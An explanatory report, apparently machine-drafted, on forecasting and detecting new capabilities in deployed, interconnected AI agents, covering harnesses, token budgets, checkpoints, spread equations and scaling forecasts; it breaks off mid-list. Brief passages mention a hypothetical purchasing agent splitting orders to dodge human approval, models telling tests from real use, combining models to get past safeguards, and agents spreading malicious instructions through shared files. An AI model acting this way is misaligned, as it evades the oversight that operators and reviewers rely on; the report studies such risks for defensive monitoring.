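# Detecting and forecasting emergent capabilities in deployed, interconnected AI systems

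## What a new capability means in a network of AI systems

An AI system can become able to complete tasks that it could not complete at release if a company connects it to a new tool, lets it run for longer, swaps in an updated model or has it exchange messages with other systems. AI safety researchers try to forecast and detect these gains, partly because testing before release has become less reliable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by over 100 experts, found that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous capability could go undetected until after release.

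### Model, harness, agent and agent network

A model is the trained network alone, without tools, memory or instructions. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines it as a learned function that maps a context, which may include text, images or video, to an output. Someone who pastes a paragraph into a chat window and gets a translation back has used little more than a model, since the exchange produces text and changes nothing else.

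The harness is the software around the model that manages its tools, memory, context and stopping rules. Claude Code and Codex, which let Anthropic's and OpenAI's models work on a programmer's files, are everyday examples. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) likens the model to an engine and the harness to the rest of the vehicle, which includes a catalogue of tools, a memory that survives between sessions and a verifier that checks whether the task is done. Some writers use "harness" only for the software that runs the loop and call the added tools and memory a "scaffold". This report uses "harness" for both, because both change what the same model can do.

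An agent is a model in a harness that lets it act through tools toward a goal. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes a loop in which the agent plans a step, acts, observes the outcome and starts again. For example, an assistant arranging a meeting reads two calendars, sends an invitation, receives a refusal and tries another day.

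Agents form a network when they can affect one another, whether through direct messages, shared files, shared tools or a market. Suppose two colleagues each use an assistant, and one assistant moves a meeting in the office calendar. The other reads the change and rebooks a train. Each assistant's actions now depend on the other's, although neither colleague planned this. Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups in mid-2026 and found that organisations rarely connect agents on purpose, but that agents serving different employees may already affect one another through documents, calendars and code. A firm's list of the agents it has bought is therefore a poor guide to its network. Each running copy of an agent also counts as a separate agent because it has its own context, and a flaw in the shared design can appear in every copy at once.

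### Capability and propensity

A capability is what a system can do under stated conditions and resources. For example, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that asking a model to "think step by step" can make it much better at mathematics without further training. A claim that a model cannot do something is therefore incomplete without details of the harness, tools, running time and elicitation, meaning the effort testers spent to bring out the model's best performance. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes competence, which is having a capability, from performance, which is successfully displaying it. Tests measure performance, and elicitation narrows the gap between the two.

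A model's answers to questions do not establish how an agent built on it will behave. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) identifies differences between the two in inputs, outputs, interactions and internal processing, any of which could make the inference invalid. The paper describes its case as preliminary and the question as open.

Propensity is how often a system does a thing when it could. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, express the difference mathematically. The standard model of a capability, which they take from educational testing, gives the chance of success on a task as

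P = σ(a(θ − b)),

where θ is the system's ability, b the task's difficulty, a the steepness of the curve and σ the logistic function, which climbs from 0 to 1. When ability equals difficulty the chance is one half, and more ability always helps. A propensity can be too strong as well as too weak. The researchers therefore multiply a rising curve by a falling one, which produces a hill with a band of suitable values in the middle. Their example offers $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 or a 1% chance of $500. The expected values are $10, $15 and $5, so a slightly over-cautious system takes the first option, a reckless one takes the third, and both lose money although neither need lack the arithmetic.

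They then pushed models from six families in either direction on traits such as risk aversion, and found that propensity and capability together predicted results better than either did alone. The questions were deliberately easy and multiple-choice, so the result supports the distinction but doesn't show that anyone can measure propensities this well in agents doing long, open-ended work.

An incident can result from a new capability, a change in propensity, or neither. Suppose a firm finds its purchasing agent splitting a large order in two, so that each half falls below the sum that requires human approval. The agent may have gained this capability only recently, when an update gave it access to the approval rules. Or it may have been able to split orders all along, and a new instruction to save time made it do so more often, which is a change in propensity. It may also be that neither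 changed and the agent now handles more orders. If it splits 1 in 10,000 orders, that is about one every four years at 200 orders a month, and two a month at 20,000.

To tell these cases apart, an investigator can restore the earlier version with its earlier tools and try hard to produce the behaviour. If the behaviour appears, the capability is old, but failing to produce it is much weaker evidence that the capability is new. CFG's *Unexpected capabilities*, an article from a European think tank, notes that one lie in a hundred tests is strong evidence that a model can lie, while no lies in a hundred tests prove only that it did not lie in those tests. Even if the tests were independent and perfectly representative of real use, finding no lies in a hundred would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a lying rate of up to about 3%. The model may also have been able to lie but had no tendency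 to do so. The distinction between capability and propensity matters for the repair, because withdrawing access to a tool removes a capability, whereas changing an instruction affects only a propensity.

### Two meanings of emergence

Researchers and journalists describe unexpected abilities as "emergent", but the term predates AI. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) credits the philosopher G. H. Lewes with coining it in 1877 and the physicist Philip Anderson with making the idea widely known in his 1972 essay "More Is Different". Anderson argued that new properties appear at each level of complexity and cannot be found by simply extrapolating from a few particles. Ant colonies and market prices are standard examples. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) adds the stricter condition that the system must permit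 a new, shorter description that still predicts its behaviour. For example, engineers can predict the flow of water from bulk quantities such as mass and pressure without following each molecule. In this tradition, the change does not have to be abrupt to count as emergent.

In work on language models, "emergence" has a narrower meaning. Emergence with scale refers to an ability that larger models have and smaller ones lack, and that nobody foresaw from the smaller ones. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of cases, of which the best known is three-digit arithmetic. In the figures for addition, which Krakauer and colleagues repeat, a model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) scored 1%, one with 13 billion scored 8%, and one with 175 billion scored 80%. Researchers disagree about how far such jumps result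 from scoring answers as entirely right or entirely wrong.

Another case in the same paper shows how a sound negative result can mislead. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance at judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be at fault. A later model, PaLM, beat chance when scaled up to 540 billion parameters, without the architectural change they had proposed. Wei and colleagues also warn that the size at which an ability appears is not fixed, since better training data can produce the ability in smaller models.

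The other meaning applies to groups and is closer to Anderson's. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) defines emergent behaviour as system behaviour that arises from interactions between components and that nobody can deduce by studying the components separately. This can happen without any model getting larger. The hypothesis that general intelligence may first appear in a group of agents relies on this kind of emergence.

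Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, propose a way to make such claims testable. They take the information that two agents' behaviour carries about an outcome and split it into four parts:

total = redundant + unique to the first + unique to the second + synergistic.

Redundant information is available from either agent alone, while synergistic information is available only from both together. If two people each toss a fair coin, seeing one coin gives no information about whether the two match, but seeing both gives the answer, so all of the information is synergistic. Under this criterion, a group's behaviour is emergent only if it carries synergistic information about an outcome that matters to the task. The criterion does not depend on how anyone scores performance, but analysts still have to choose among several incompatible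 formulas for redundancy, and the full calculation becomes unmanageable with six or more agents. For groups that large, they analyse pairs or small subsets, or use summary measures.

A group can also show synergy without having a useful ability. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) had groups of ten agents propose whole numbers whose sum should match a hidden target. The agents did not know the group's size or one another's guesses, and learned only whether the sum was too high or too low. Groups without special instructions showed strong synergy over time but little coordination. Riedl and Rosas report that neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success; groups did better when they had both, meaning different roles and a common aim. The experiment is good evidence of coordination, but a single agent with the same feedback could also have found the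 target by repeatedly halving the range.

That missing comparison is what the term collective capability adds. It means an ability of a group that none of its members shows alone with the same total resources. Ten agents that solve a problem after spending ten times the computation of one agent have not yet shown a collective capability, because the single agent might have solved it with ten times as long to work. An equal-budget comparison, in which testers give the group and the single agent the same total tokens, calls or cost, is the way to find out. (Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.)

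### Transitions and the review interval

Wei and colleagues borrow the phrase "phase transition" from physics to describe a jump in ability as model size increases, not as time passes. People who run a network most need to know whether they will review it again before a change is complete. For their purposes, a transition is a change in what the network can do that is fast compared with how often someone reviews it. Dividing the duration of the change by the time between reviews gives a rough measure of this. If the result is below one, at most one review falls within the change, and reviewers may see the network only before and after it.

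The same growth in capability can be a sudden transition for one organisation and a gradual change for another, depending on how often each reviews its systems. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that coding agents could reliably complete some tasks that take a human programmer about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. An organisation that reviewed yearly would have seen this threefold gain as a single step, while one that reviewed monthly would have seen rises of about 10% each time if growth had been even. Changes that pass between agents can be much faster. Reid and colleagues note that a failure can cascade through a network faster than a person can intervene, and a weekly review is no better than a yearly one against such a change.

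A transition can happen without either kind of emergence. If a firm gives all its agents a payment tool overnight, the network can do something new by morning, and anyone who knew of the plan could have predicted it. A collective capability that develops over two years under monthly review is emergent, but it is not a transition.

### The form of a testable forecast

A forecast becomes testable once it specifies the system, task, resources, success threshold, date and probability. Warnings like "agents may learn to coordinate" are common, but no event could show them to be wrong. The table turns this warning into a testable forecast, using made-up figures.

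| Element | What the warning leaves open | A testable version |
|---|---|---|
| System | Which agents, with what links between them | Ten copies of the coding agent that a firm has in service on the test date, linked only through files in a shared code repository |
| Task | What counts as coordination | Repair 50 unpublished software faults, each spread over three components, when each agent may edit only one component and nobody has told the agents how to divide the work |
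| Resources | How much time, computation and help | For each fault, 20 million tokens in total, four hours and no human help |
| Success threshold | How well, and compared with what | The group repairs at least 30 faults, and one agent with access to all three components and the same resources repairs at most 15 |
| Date | When | A test on 31 March 2027 |
| Probability | "May" fits anything from 1% to 99% | 20% |

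Each entry rules out a way for a forecaster to claim success unfairly. Without the single-agent comparison, a forecaster could claim success when the improvement came entirely from the extra tokens. The threshold needs as much care, because a system that succeeds 50% of the time has different uses and risks from one that succeeds 80% of the time. Reid and colleagues illustrate the progress of agents with a chart from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The chart shows the length of task that agents complete with 80% success, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. This length is called a time horizon, and it is longer for the same agent at a 50% threshold.

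Someone must also run the test. Otherwise, if no coordination is visible by April, the prediction will seem to have failed when there is only a lack of evidence. Checking the probability requires a series of forecasts. About one in five of the events to which a forecaster assigns 20% should happen.

A forecast of propensity, unlike one of capability, must give a rate of behavior in ordinary use. For example, it might predict that in the first quarter of 2027 the firm's agents will, without being told to, leave files that redirect another agent's work in at least 1 of every 1,000 sessions. The firm can't infer this rate from a 20% chance that the agents can coordinate under test, so it may need both numbers.

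Precise forecasts can still be badly wrong, but their errors are visible. CSET describes forecasting competitions that Berkeley professor Jacob Steinhardt ran with real money. Researchers' 2021 predictions greatly underestimated how language models would perform on certain tasks by 2022, but their 2022 predictions for the following year were much closer. CSET also notes that researchers cannot predict a capability nobody thought to measure, no matter how precisely they state their forecasts.

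The work therefore has to include both forecasting and monitoring. It begins with mapping how capabilities arise after release and spread between systems. Forecasters then extrapolate from scale and past trends, adjust for differences between testing and use, and estimate how much more a group of agents can do than one agent on the same budget. To catch changes the forecasts miss, operators decide what to record and who may see it, look for sudden changes in the records, and check what each one is. After an incident, investigators compare what happened with what the forecasts and monitoring had led people to expect, and forecasters use the comparison to correct their next forecasts.

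## How capabilities arise after release and spread between systems

An operator, a developer or an outsider can give a deployed system a new capability. Once one agent has a capability, others can acquire it through shared text, shared software or training data.

### Better harnesses

The harness determines what information a model has at each step, so a poor harness can hide an ability. The ARC Prize Foundation runs ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games whose rules and goals the player has to work out. In September 2026, it tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the best score was 62.7% with the "Standard" harness and 99.9% with the "Provider Adapter". Under the Standard harness, Astra carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also includes Astra's earlier reasoning in each request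 and condenses long conversations, so Astra can build on earlier work instead of redoing it.

The two harnesses' best scores come from different settings of reasoning effort, but the gap remains when effort is the same. The Provider Adapter raised the score from 62.7% to 98.6% at the highest setting and from 17.5% to 98.0% at the low setting. Extra computation does not explain the gain either, since the Provider Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens on the 167 combinations of game and effort setting that Astra solved with both harnesses.

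People can easily mistake such a gain for an improvement in the model. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrects a comparison that many outlets, including TNW, had published between Astra's score of 99.9% and the 7.8% scored by OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. Astra's lead is therefore 55 points on the same harness, and the other 37 points of the apparent 92-point rise come from changing the harness.

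Harnesses matter for groups of agents too. Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools, had groups of agents rebuild the database program SQLite from its 835-page manual. Lin reports in *Agent swarms and the new model economics* that four hours of work with the old harness produced databases that passed between 11% and 77% of a hidden test suite. With a new harness and the same models, the range was 73% to 85%. Much of the improvement came from keeping agents out of one another's way. In one run with the old harness, agents collided over the same files more than 70,000 times before Cursor paused it, while the matching run with the new harness had fewer than 1,000 collisions.

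This was a company's test of its own product, with few runs. The result also shows that a gain can depend on the deadline. With one combination of models, both harnesses eventually produced a database that passed every test, so the new harness made the work faster and the code much shorter, but the ability was already present.

### More computation per task

Operators also set how long an agent may work. An agent can use extra computation for one long attempt, in which it explores and corrects its mistakes, or for several separate attempts. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, there is an 88% chance that at least one of 20 independent attempts will succeed. Making several attempts is only useful if a person or an automatic check can tell which one succeeded.

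*More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), measured how token budgets affect agents' performance on cybersecurity tasks. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task lengthened the best models' time horizon, at 80% success, from roughly 2 hours to 14. For about 8% of the tasks, agents succeeded only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. A low limit affects long tasks most, because agents need more computation for tasks that take skilled humans longer. An operator could therefore produce what looks like a sevenfold jump in ability just by raising the token budget.

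Researchers disagree about how long performance keeps improving as AI systems use more tokens. On simulated network attacks, AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that increasing the number of tokens from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, with no plateau. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* found that performance levelled off beyond some number of tokens in every release period it examined.

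The two findings are largely consistent. AISI's scores rose with the logarithm of the token budget, so each tenfold increase improved them by about the same amount and each extra token helped less. MIRI also found that the largest useful budget has grown over time, so recent models would plateau at larger budgets. Some plateaus may come from the test itself. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that a limit on turns or time can stop an agent that was still making progress.

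How much extra computation helps also depends on the task. AISI found that every model's performance on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, levelled off within its usual token budget. Extra computation seems to help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. It therefore makes sense to treat a higher token limit as a possible source of new capabilities, particularly for coding and security agents.

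### Newer checkpoints

A checkpoint is a copy of a model's parameters saved at one point in training. A developer can deploy a later checkpoint under the same product name, so users may not know that the model has changed.

AISI tested two checkpoints of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on an undefended corporate network. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. The first checkpoint completed it in 3 of 10 attempts (AISI, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*), and the newer one in 6 of 10 (AISI, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*). Anthropic's partners also received the newer checkpoint, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

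Testers can learn very little about the size of the improvement from ten runs of each checkpoint. The 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is about 7% to 65% with 3 successes in 10, and about 26% to 88% with 6. If the two checkpoints were equally able and 9 of the 20 runs succeeded, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 37% of the time. Testers would need about 40 runs of each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 30% to 60%.

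The newer checkpoint also completed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, which is some further evidence of improvement because the earlier checkpoint had never completed it. AISI concludes that notable jumps do not always require a new model release. That is plausible, but the change from 3 to 6 does not show that ability doubled.

### Tools, memory and fine-tuning

Tools let a model do things it cannot do, or cannot do reliably, by producing text alone. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a harness with a sandbox, a closed-off space where it could write and run programs. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a program to find its way, added rules for combat, modelled the guards' patrols and wrote a script to compare its predictions with what happened. ARC Prize treats such results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. If an operator keeps the programs, the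 next agent can start with a working maze solver.

Memory can carry over what an agent has learned as well as what it has built. In *AgentFugue*, Hu, Qian and colleagues (2026) connected pairs of agents through a "hub", a separate model that keeps shared notes. Whenever an agent's working text reaches a set length, the hub condenses it into a note on what the agent has established, tried and ruled out. The other agent can read the note and ask for details.

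On 200 questions from BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches, pairs of agents that shared notes as they worked scored 71.2%, while pairs that only combined their results at the end scored 59.0%. All agents had the same tools and interaction budget, although the hub also used some computation. With 200 questions, sampling error could account for several points of the 12-point difference.

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on a smaller and more specialised set of examples. Unlike adding tools or memory, it changes the model's parameters. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned only the hub, not the agents' own models. They first trained it to imitate notes from a "teacher" model, then rewarded it for notes that helped the agents reach correct answers. The 12-point gain reflects both the hub's design and its training, so it does not measure the effect of fine-tuning alone.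 Such an update also makes record-keeping harder, because a list of the agents' model versions would show no change.

Fine-tuning probably improves capabilities most where a computer can check the answers. Reid and colleagues attribute much of the recent progress in agents to training that rewards verifiable results. They note that agents struggle most in fields such as law, where a qualified person has to check the work.

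### Combined models

Someone can also obtain an ability by combining models that each lack part of it. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, showed that an adversary can split a harmful task, giving the difficult but harmless-looking parts to a capable model with strong safeguards and the easy but harmful parts to a weaker model that will comply. In their experiments, combinations produced vulnerable code, hacking scripts and manipulative tweets at much higher rates than either model alone.

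The stronger model has the capability but refuses, which is a matter of propensity, while the weaker model complies but lacks the capability. Testing each model alone could correctly show that both are safe and still miss what they can do together. The stronger model need not malfunction or produce anything harmful, so improving its refusals may not help. A year later, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025), in *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide*, found that a widely used security guide still omitted this threat and proposed adding it.

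Combining models can also make an existing ability cheaper. In Lin's experiment, having GPT-5.5 both plan and write the database cost $10,565. Having Claude Opus 4.8 plan it and a cheaper model write the code produced a result of similar quality for $1,339. Many more people can afford to use the ability at about an eighth of the price.

### How an ability passes between agents

An agent can acquire a technique from another agent by reading it, because a technique is often just text or code, such as a command that works, a way of dividing a problem or a list of approaches that failed. Techniques spread fastest through messages and shared files, because each agent that reads the text can use it at once and pass it on. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) note in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* that in July 2026 about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents exchanged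 more than 70,000 messages and files during an attack on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

One file can reach a large part of a network. In one of Cursor's old runs, 1,173 agents touched the same file. But an agent that learns a technique only from a message loses it when its session ends, unless the harness saves it.

Shared packages and skill libraries last longer. A package is software that other programs install, and a skill library is a collection of instructions and programs that agents load when a task needs them. Cursor's new harness includes a similar collection, the Field Guide, which the agents write and edit. The harness inserts the Field Guide's index into every agent's context at the start, so one agent's discovery can reach all later agents without their looking for it. A mistake or a malicious instruction would spread just as efficiently. Lin calls the early results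 promising but gives no separate figure for the Field Guide's gain.

Capabilities spread most slowly through training data. Cursor has used its groups of agents to generate billions of tokens of synthetic training data, meaning text that models produce for training other models. A later model can learn a technique from such data, which then reaches all of that model's users at once. This kind of spread is also the hardest to reverse, because deleting a file from a shared folder does not remove what a model has already learned from it.

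### A logistic model of spread

A simple equation gives an idea of how long an operator has to respond. Let p be the share of agents that hold a technique. Let r be the spread rate: the number of other agents to which each holder passes the technique per hour while almost nobody else has it. The share then grows according to

dp/dt = r p (1 − p).

Growth is slow at first because few agents can pass the technique on, and slow at the end because most contacts are with agents that already have it. This produces an S-shaped logistic curve. The time taken to rise from an initial share p₀ to a share p is

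t = (1/r) ln[p(1 − p₀) / (p₀(1 − p))].

Suppose 1% of agents hold a technique and r is 0.5 per hour, so each holder initially passes it to one other agent every two hours. Half the agents hold it after ln(99)/0.5, or about 9.2 hours, and 90% hold it after ln(891)/0.5, or about 13.6 hours. If the share is 1% just after a daily review, more than 99.9% of agents hold the technique by the next review.

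The share of agents holding the technique rises from 10% to 90% in 8.8 hours, or 0.37 of the time between daily reviews, so this is a transition in the sense defined earlier. Reviewing every four hours would help, since the first review would come when about 7% of agents held the technique. But if the operator then took four hours to respond, the share would reach about 36%.

The table shows how the result changes with the starting share and the spread rate.

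| Starting share | Spread rate per hour | Hours until half hold it | Hours until 90% hold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5 | 9.2 | 13.6 |
| 0.1% | 0.5 | 13.8 | 18.2 |
| 1% | 0.25 | 18.4 | 27.2 |
| 1% | 1.0 | 4.6 | 6.8 |

Halving the spread rate delays the halfway point by 9.2 hours, whereas cutting the starting share to a tenth delays it by only 4.6. Restricting which agents can write to a shared folder may therefore delay the spread more than finding most of the first holders. Nobody knows the rate in advance, but an operator could estimate it from early counts. For example, a rise from 1% to 2% in 1.4 hours implies a rate of 0.5. In a network of 200 agents, however, that rise is a change from two holders to four, which could easily be chance.

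The model assumes that any agent is equally likely to meet any other, that a single contact can be enough to pass on the technique, that every agent can use it and that none loses it. It also assumes a constant rate and enough agents for chance to average out. Real networks can break each of these assumptions, and the resulting errors do not all go in the same direction.

A shared file can make a technique spread much faster at the start, because agents do not have to wait to meet another agent that has it. If each agent without the technique reads a file containing it at a rate of 0.5 per hour, the growth equation becomes dp/dt = 0.5(1 − p). Starting from 1%, half the agents have the technique after about 1.4 hours. If a harness inserts the file into every agent at the start, as Cursor's does, each agent adopts the technique when it starts.

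Agents that lose what they have learned slow the spread or stop it. If holders restart with empty memories at a rate of d per hour, the equation gains a loss term:

dp/dt = r p (1 − p) − d p.

With r at 0.5 and d at 0.3, the share of agents with the technique settles at 1 − d/r, or 40%. At the same r, the technique dies out if d is at least 0.5, meaning sessions average two hours or less. This holds only if a restart clears every copy, because an agent could otherwise recover the technique from a saved file.

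Sparse connections usually cause delay as well. Passaro and colleagues simulated populations of 1,000 to 100,000 agents that met in pairs and tried to agree on a word. With 10,000 agents that imitated Alibaba's QwQ model, agreement took between 1.3 and 12.2 times as long when each agent had four neighbours as when any agent could meet any other. With 16 neighbours, it took at most 1.8 times as long. Agents that imitated two of the other three models also agreed more slowly on sparse networks, but those that imitated Meta's Llama sometimes agreed faster. Agreeing on a word differs from learning a technique, so these multiples only show how large an error might result from ignoring a network's structure.

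### Conventions and tipping points

The logistic model suits a technique that helps an agent regardless of what other agents do, but a convention, such as a file format or a code word, helps only if others use it too. Conventions affect what agents can do because sharing one lets them divide work or exchange information in ways they otherwise could not. But while a new convention is rare, agents that try it mostly fail to coordinate, so it may disappear unless enough of them use it at once. The tipping point is the share of agents that must use a convention before it begins to take over.

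Adding a tipping point c to the logistic equation gives a rough picture:

dp/dt = r p (1 − p)(p − c).

If c is 25%, a convention that starts at 20% dies out, while one that starts at 30% takes over. Someone watching for the steady early growth of a logistic curve would see no such growth until a group of agents pushed the convention's share past c.

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, studied how conventions form and change in groups of language models. Most groups had 24 agents, all running the same model. At each step, two randomly chosen agents each picked a name from a list of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if their names matched and lost 50 if they didn't. The agents could see only their own last five meetings, and their instructions did not mention a group. Every group settled on a single name, within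 about 15 rounds for three of the four models. Groups of up to 200 agents also settled on one name.

The researchers then took groups that already agreed on one of two names and added committed agents, which always gave the other name. The share of committed agents needed to convert the group ranged from 2% (one agent in a group of 48) to 67% (16 agents in a group of 24), depending on the model and on which name the group had started with. Groups running Llama 3.1 abandoned one of the names without any committed agents. In similar experiments with people, the threshold was 25%.

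Barrie and Törnberg objected that the models might recognise the game from their training data and reproduce its known outcome. They also considered agreement trivial when agents tend to repeat whatever last worked. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) answered that repeating the first successful name would leave different pairs stuck on different names. When Flint Ashery and colleagues asked several models about the game, every answer described two players, not a population. A model following a remembered script should keep to the established name, but committed minorities overturned it.

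This is a good answer on tipping, although it cannot rule out some influence from training data. A larger limitation is that the names were interchangeable and adopting one had no downside for the agents. The experiments do not measure how much agents might resist a convention that interfered with their assigned work.

Results from small groups may not carry over to large ones. *Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of committed agents needed to change a group's choice of word can rise or fall as the population grows, before settling at a stable value. This share also depends heavily on the direction of change. In a mathematical model of large populations of agents running a DeepSeek model, a committed 3% could move the group from one emotion word to another, but the reverse change took more than 63%.

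An adversary may also be able to change a convention by going through an intermediate one, sometimes even when no direct attempt could succeed. Fewer than 10% of the routes with one intermediate step needed a smaller total commitment than the direct change, but because such shortcuts exist, resistance to one rival convention is poor evidence of resistance to others.

The position of the committed agents can matter as much as their number. Passaro and colleagues simulated 10,000 agents on a network in which a few agents had far more connections than the rest. The median tipping threshold was 3% when the committed agents were in the best-connected positions, 16% when they were placed at random and 35% when they were in the least-connected positions. For most of the models, these networks were easier to tip than populations in which every agent could meet every other.

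The simulated agents followed tables of choice probabilities that researchers had extracted from four older models, including GPT-4o, so the exact percentages may not apply to current agents. But the order was the same in every condition they tested. An operator who knows that 5% of the agents in a network are promoting a new convention still needs to know which agents they are, because 5% could be well above or far below the threshold.

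## Forecasting capabilities from scale and past trends

A technique can spread through a network only after some agent has acquired it, so operators also need to know when a model is likely to gain a capability for the first time. Most such forecasts start with the amount of computation used in training, because it predicts training loss, one measure of a model's quality, very well. Predicting performance on a particular task from that loss is much harder.

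### From computation to a forecast

Training loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token in a text. For each token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, in units called nats. A model with an average loss of 2 nats typically gives the right token a probability of about 14%.

A forecast from scale has four steps. The forecaster starts by predicting the loss of a future model from small training runs. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, use a standard formula by Hoffmann and colleagues:

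L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain however large N and D became, and A, B, α and β are positive constants that researchers estimate from the small runs. The last two terms are power laws, so each doubling of N or D shrinks the corresponding term by a constant percentage. Training takes roughly C = 6ND arithmetic operations (FLOP). If a developer always divides computation between parameters and data to minimize loss, the formula reduces to L = E + kC^−γ, where k and γ are also positive constants.

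Next, the forecaster maps loss to success on a task, usually with an S-shaped (sigmoid) curve:

P = σ(s(L* − L)).

P is the share of questions the model answers correctly, L* is the loss at which it answers half of them correctly, s is the steepness of the curve, and σ is the logistic function from the earlier formula for capability.

The third step is to extrapolate by putting the future model's computation into both formulas. Suppose E is 1.70, today's model has a loss of 2.20 and γ is 0.15, so each tenfold increase in computation removes 29% of the loss above E. If L* is 2.05 and s is 20, these made-up figures give the following forecast.

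| Training computation | Loss in nats | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Today's model | 2.20 | 5% |
| 10 times as much | 2.05 | 48% |
| 100 times as much | 1.95 | 88% |

The fourth step is to state an interval, because a small error in the predicted loss can greatly change the predicted success rate. In the middle row of the example, if the predicted loss is off by 0.05 nats (about 2%) in either direction, the success rate could be anywhere from 25% to 72%. Forecasters often obtain an interval by bootstrapping, in which they draw thousands of random samples from their data, refit the curves to each sample and report the range that contains, say, 95% of the results. This interval covers noise in the data, but not the chance that the formula is wrong or that developers will change how they train models.

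The mapping from loss to success also depends on the training data. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes evidence that loss corresponds to capability as long as the training data stay the same, even if the architecture changes. A curve fitted to one developer's models therefore may not hold for a competitor's. Forecasters can partly address this by predicting the loss on one set of text from the loss on another. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) reports that this has worked for models with up to about 20 times the training computation. But even with the data held fixed, many tasks do not follow a smooth curve. *Small-Scale Experiments* cites a finding by Lourie and colleagues that as few as 39% of tasks scale reliably.

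### Are sudden jumps real?

Wei and colleagues reported cases of emergence with scale, which suggested that some abilities cannot be forecast from smaller models. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo disagreed, attributing many of the jumps in performance to the researchers' choice of metric, because all-or-nothing scoring can make steady improvement look abrupt.

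If a correct answer is ten tokens long and a model gets each token right independently with probability p, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^10.

| Accuracy per token | Average number of correct tokens | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 8 | 11% |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 60% |

The average number of correct tokens rises steadily from 5 to 8 to 9.5, while the share of perfect answers goes from almost none to a few to a majority. Small tests make the jump look even sharper. On a test with 200 questions, the weakest model has an 82% chance of getting no answers right, and it would then score the same as a model with no ability.

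The argument is a convincing explanation of many published graphs. Forecasters can also use it to estimate, from per-token accuracy in small models, when whole answers will start to succeed. The estimate is approximate because a model's errors are rarely independent. If errors tend to occur together in the same answers, more answers will be entirely right than p^10 implies.

But some tasks are all-or-nothing. A password with one wrong character doesn't work, and a program with one wrong symbol may not run. For these tasks, the jump from 0.1% to 60% success is a real change in what people can do with the model, however accuracy per token changed. A smoother metric may still help to predict the jump.

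The choice of metric does not explain every jump. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) scored models by the probability each model gave to the correct answer, a continuous measure. They still found that performance stayed flat and then rose on MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and CommonsenseQA.

### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict

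Both of those tests are multiple-choice, a format that causes a problem of its own. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, followed the calculation of a score to see where the link with training computation weakens. It has four stages:

1. The model gives the correct answer a log probability, out of everything it could write.
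2. The tester converts this into an ordinary probability.
3. The tester ignores everything except the listed answers and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1.
4. The tester marks the question right if the correct answer has the highest probability, and wrong otherwise.

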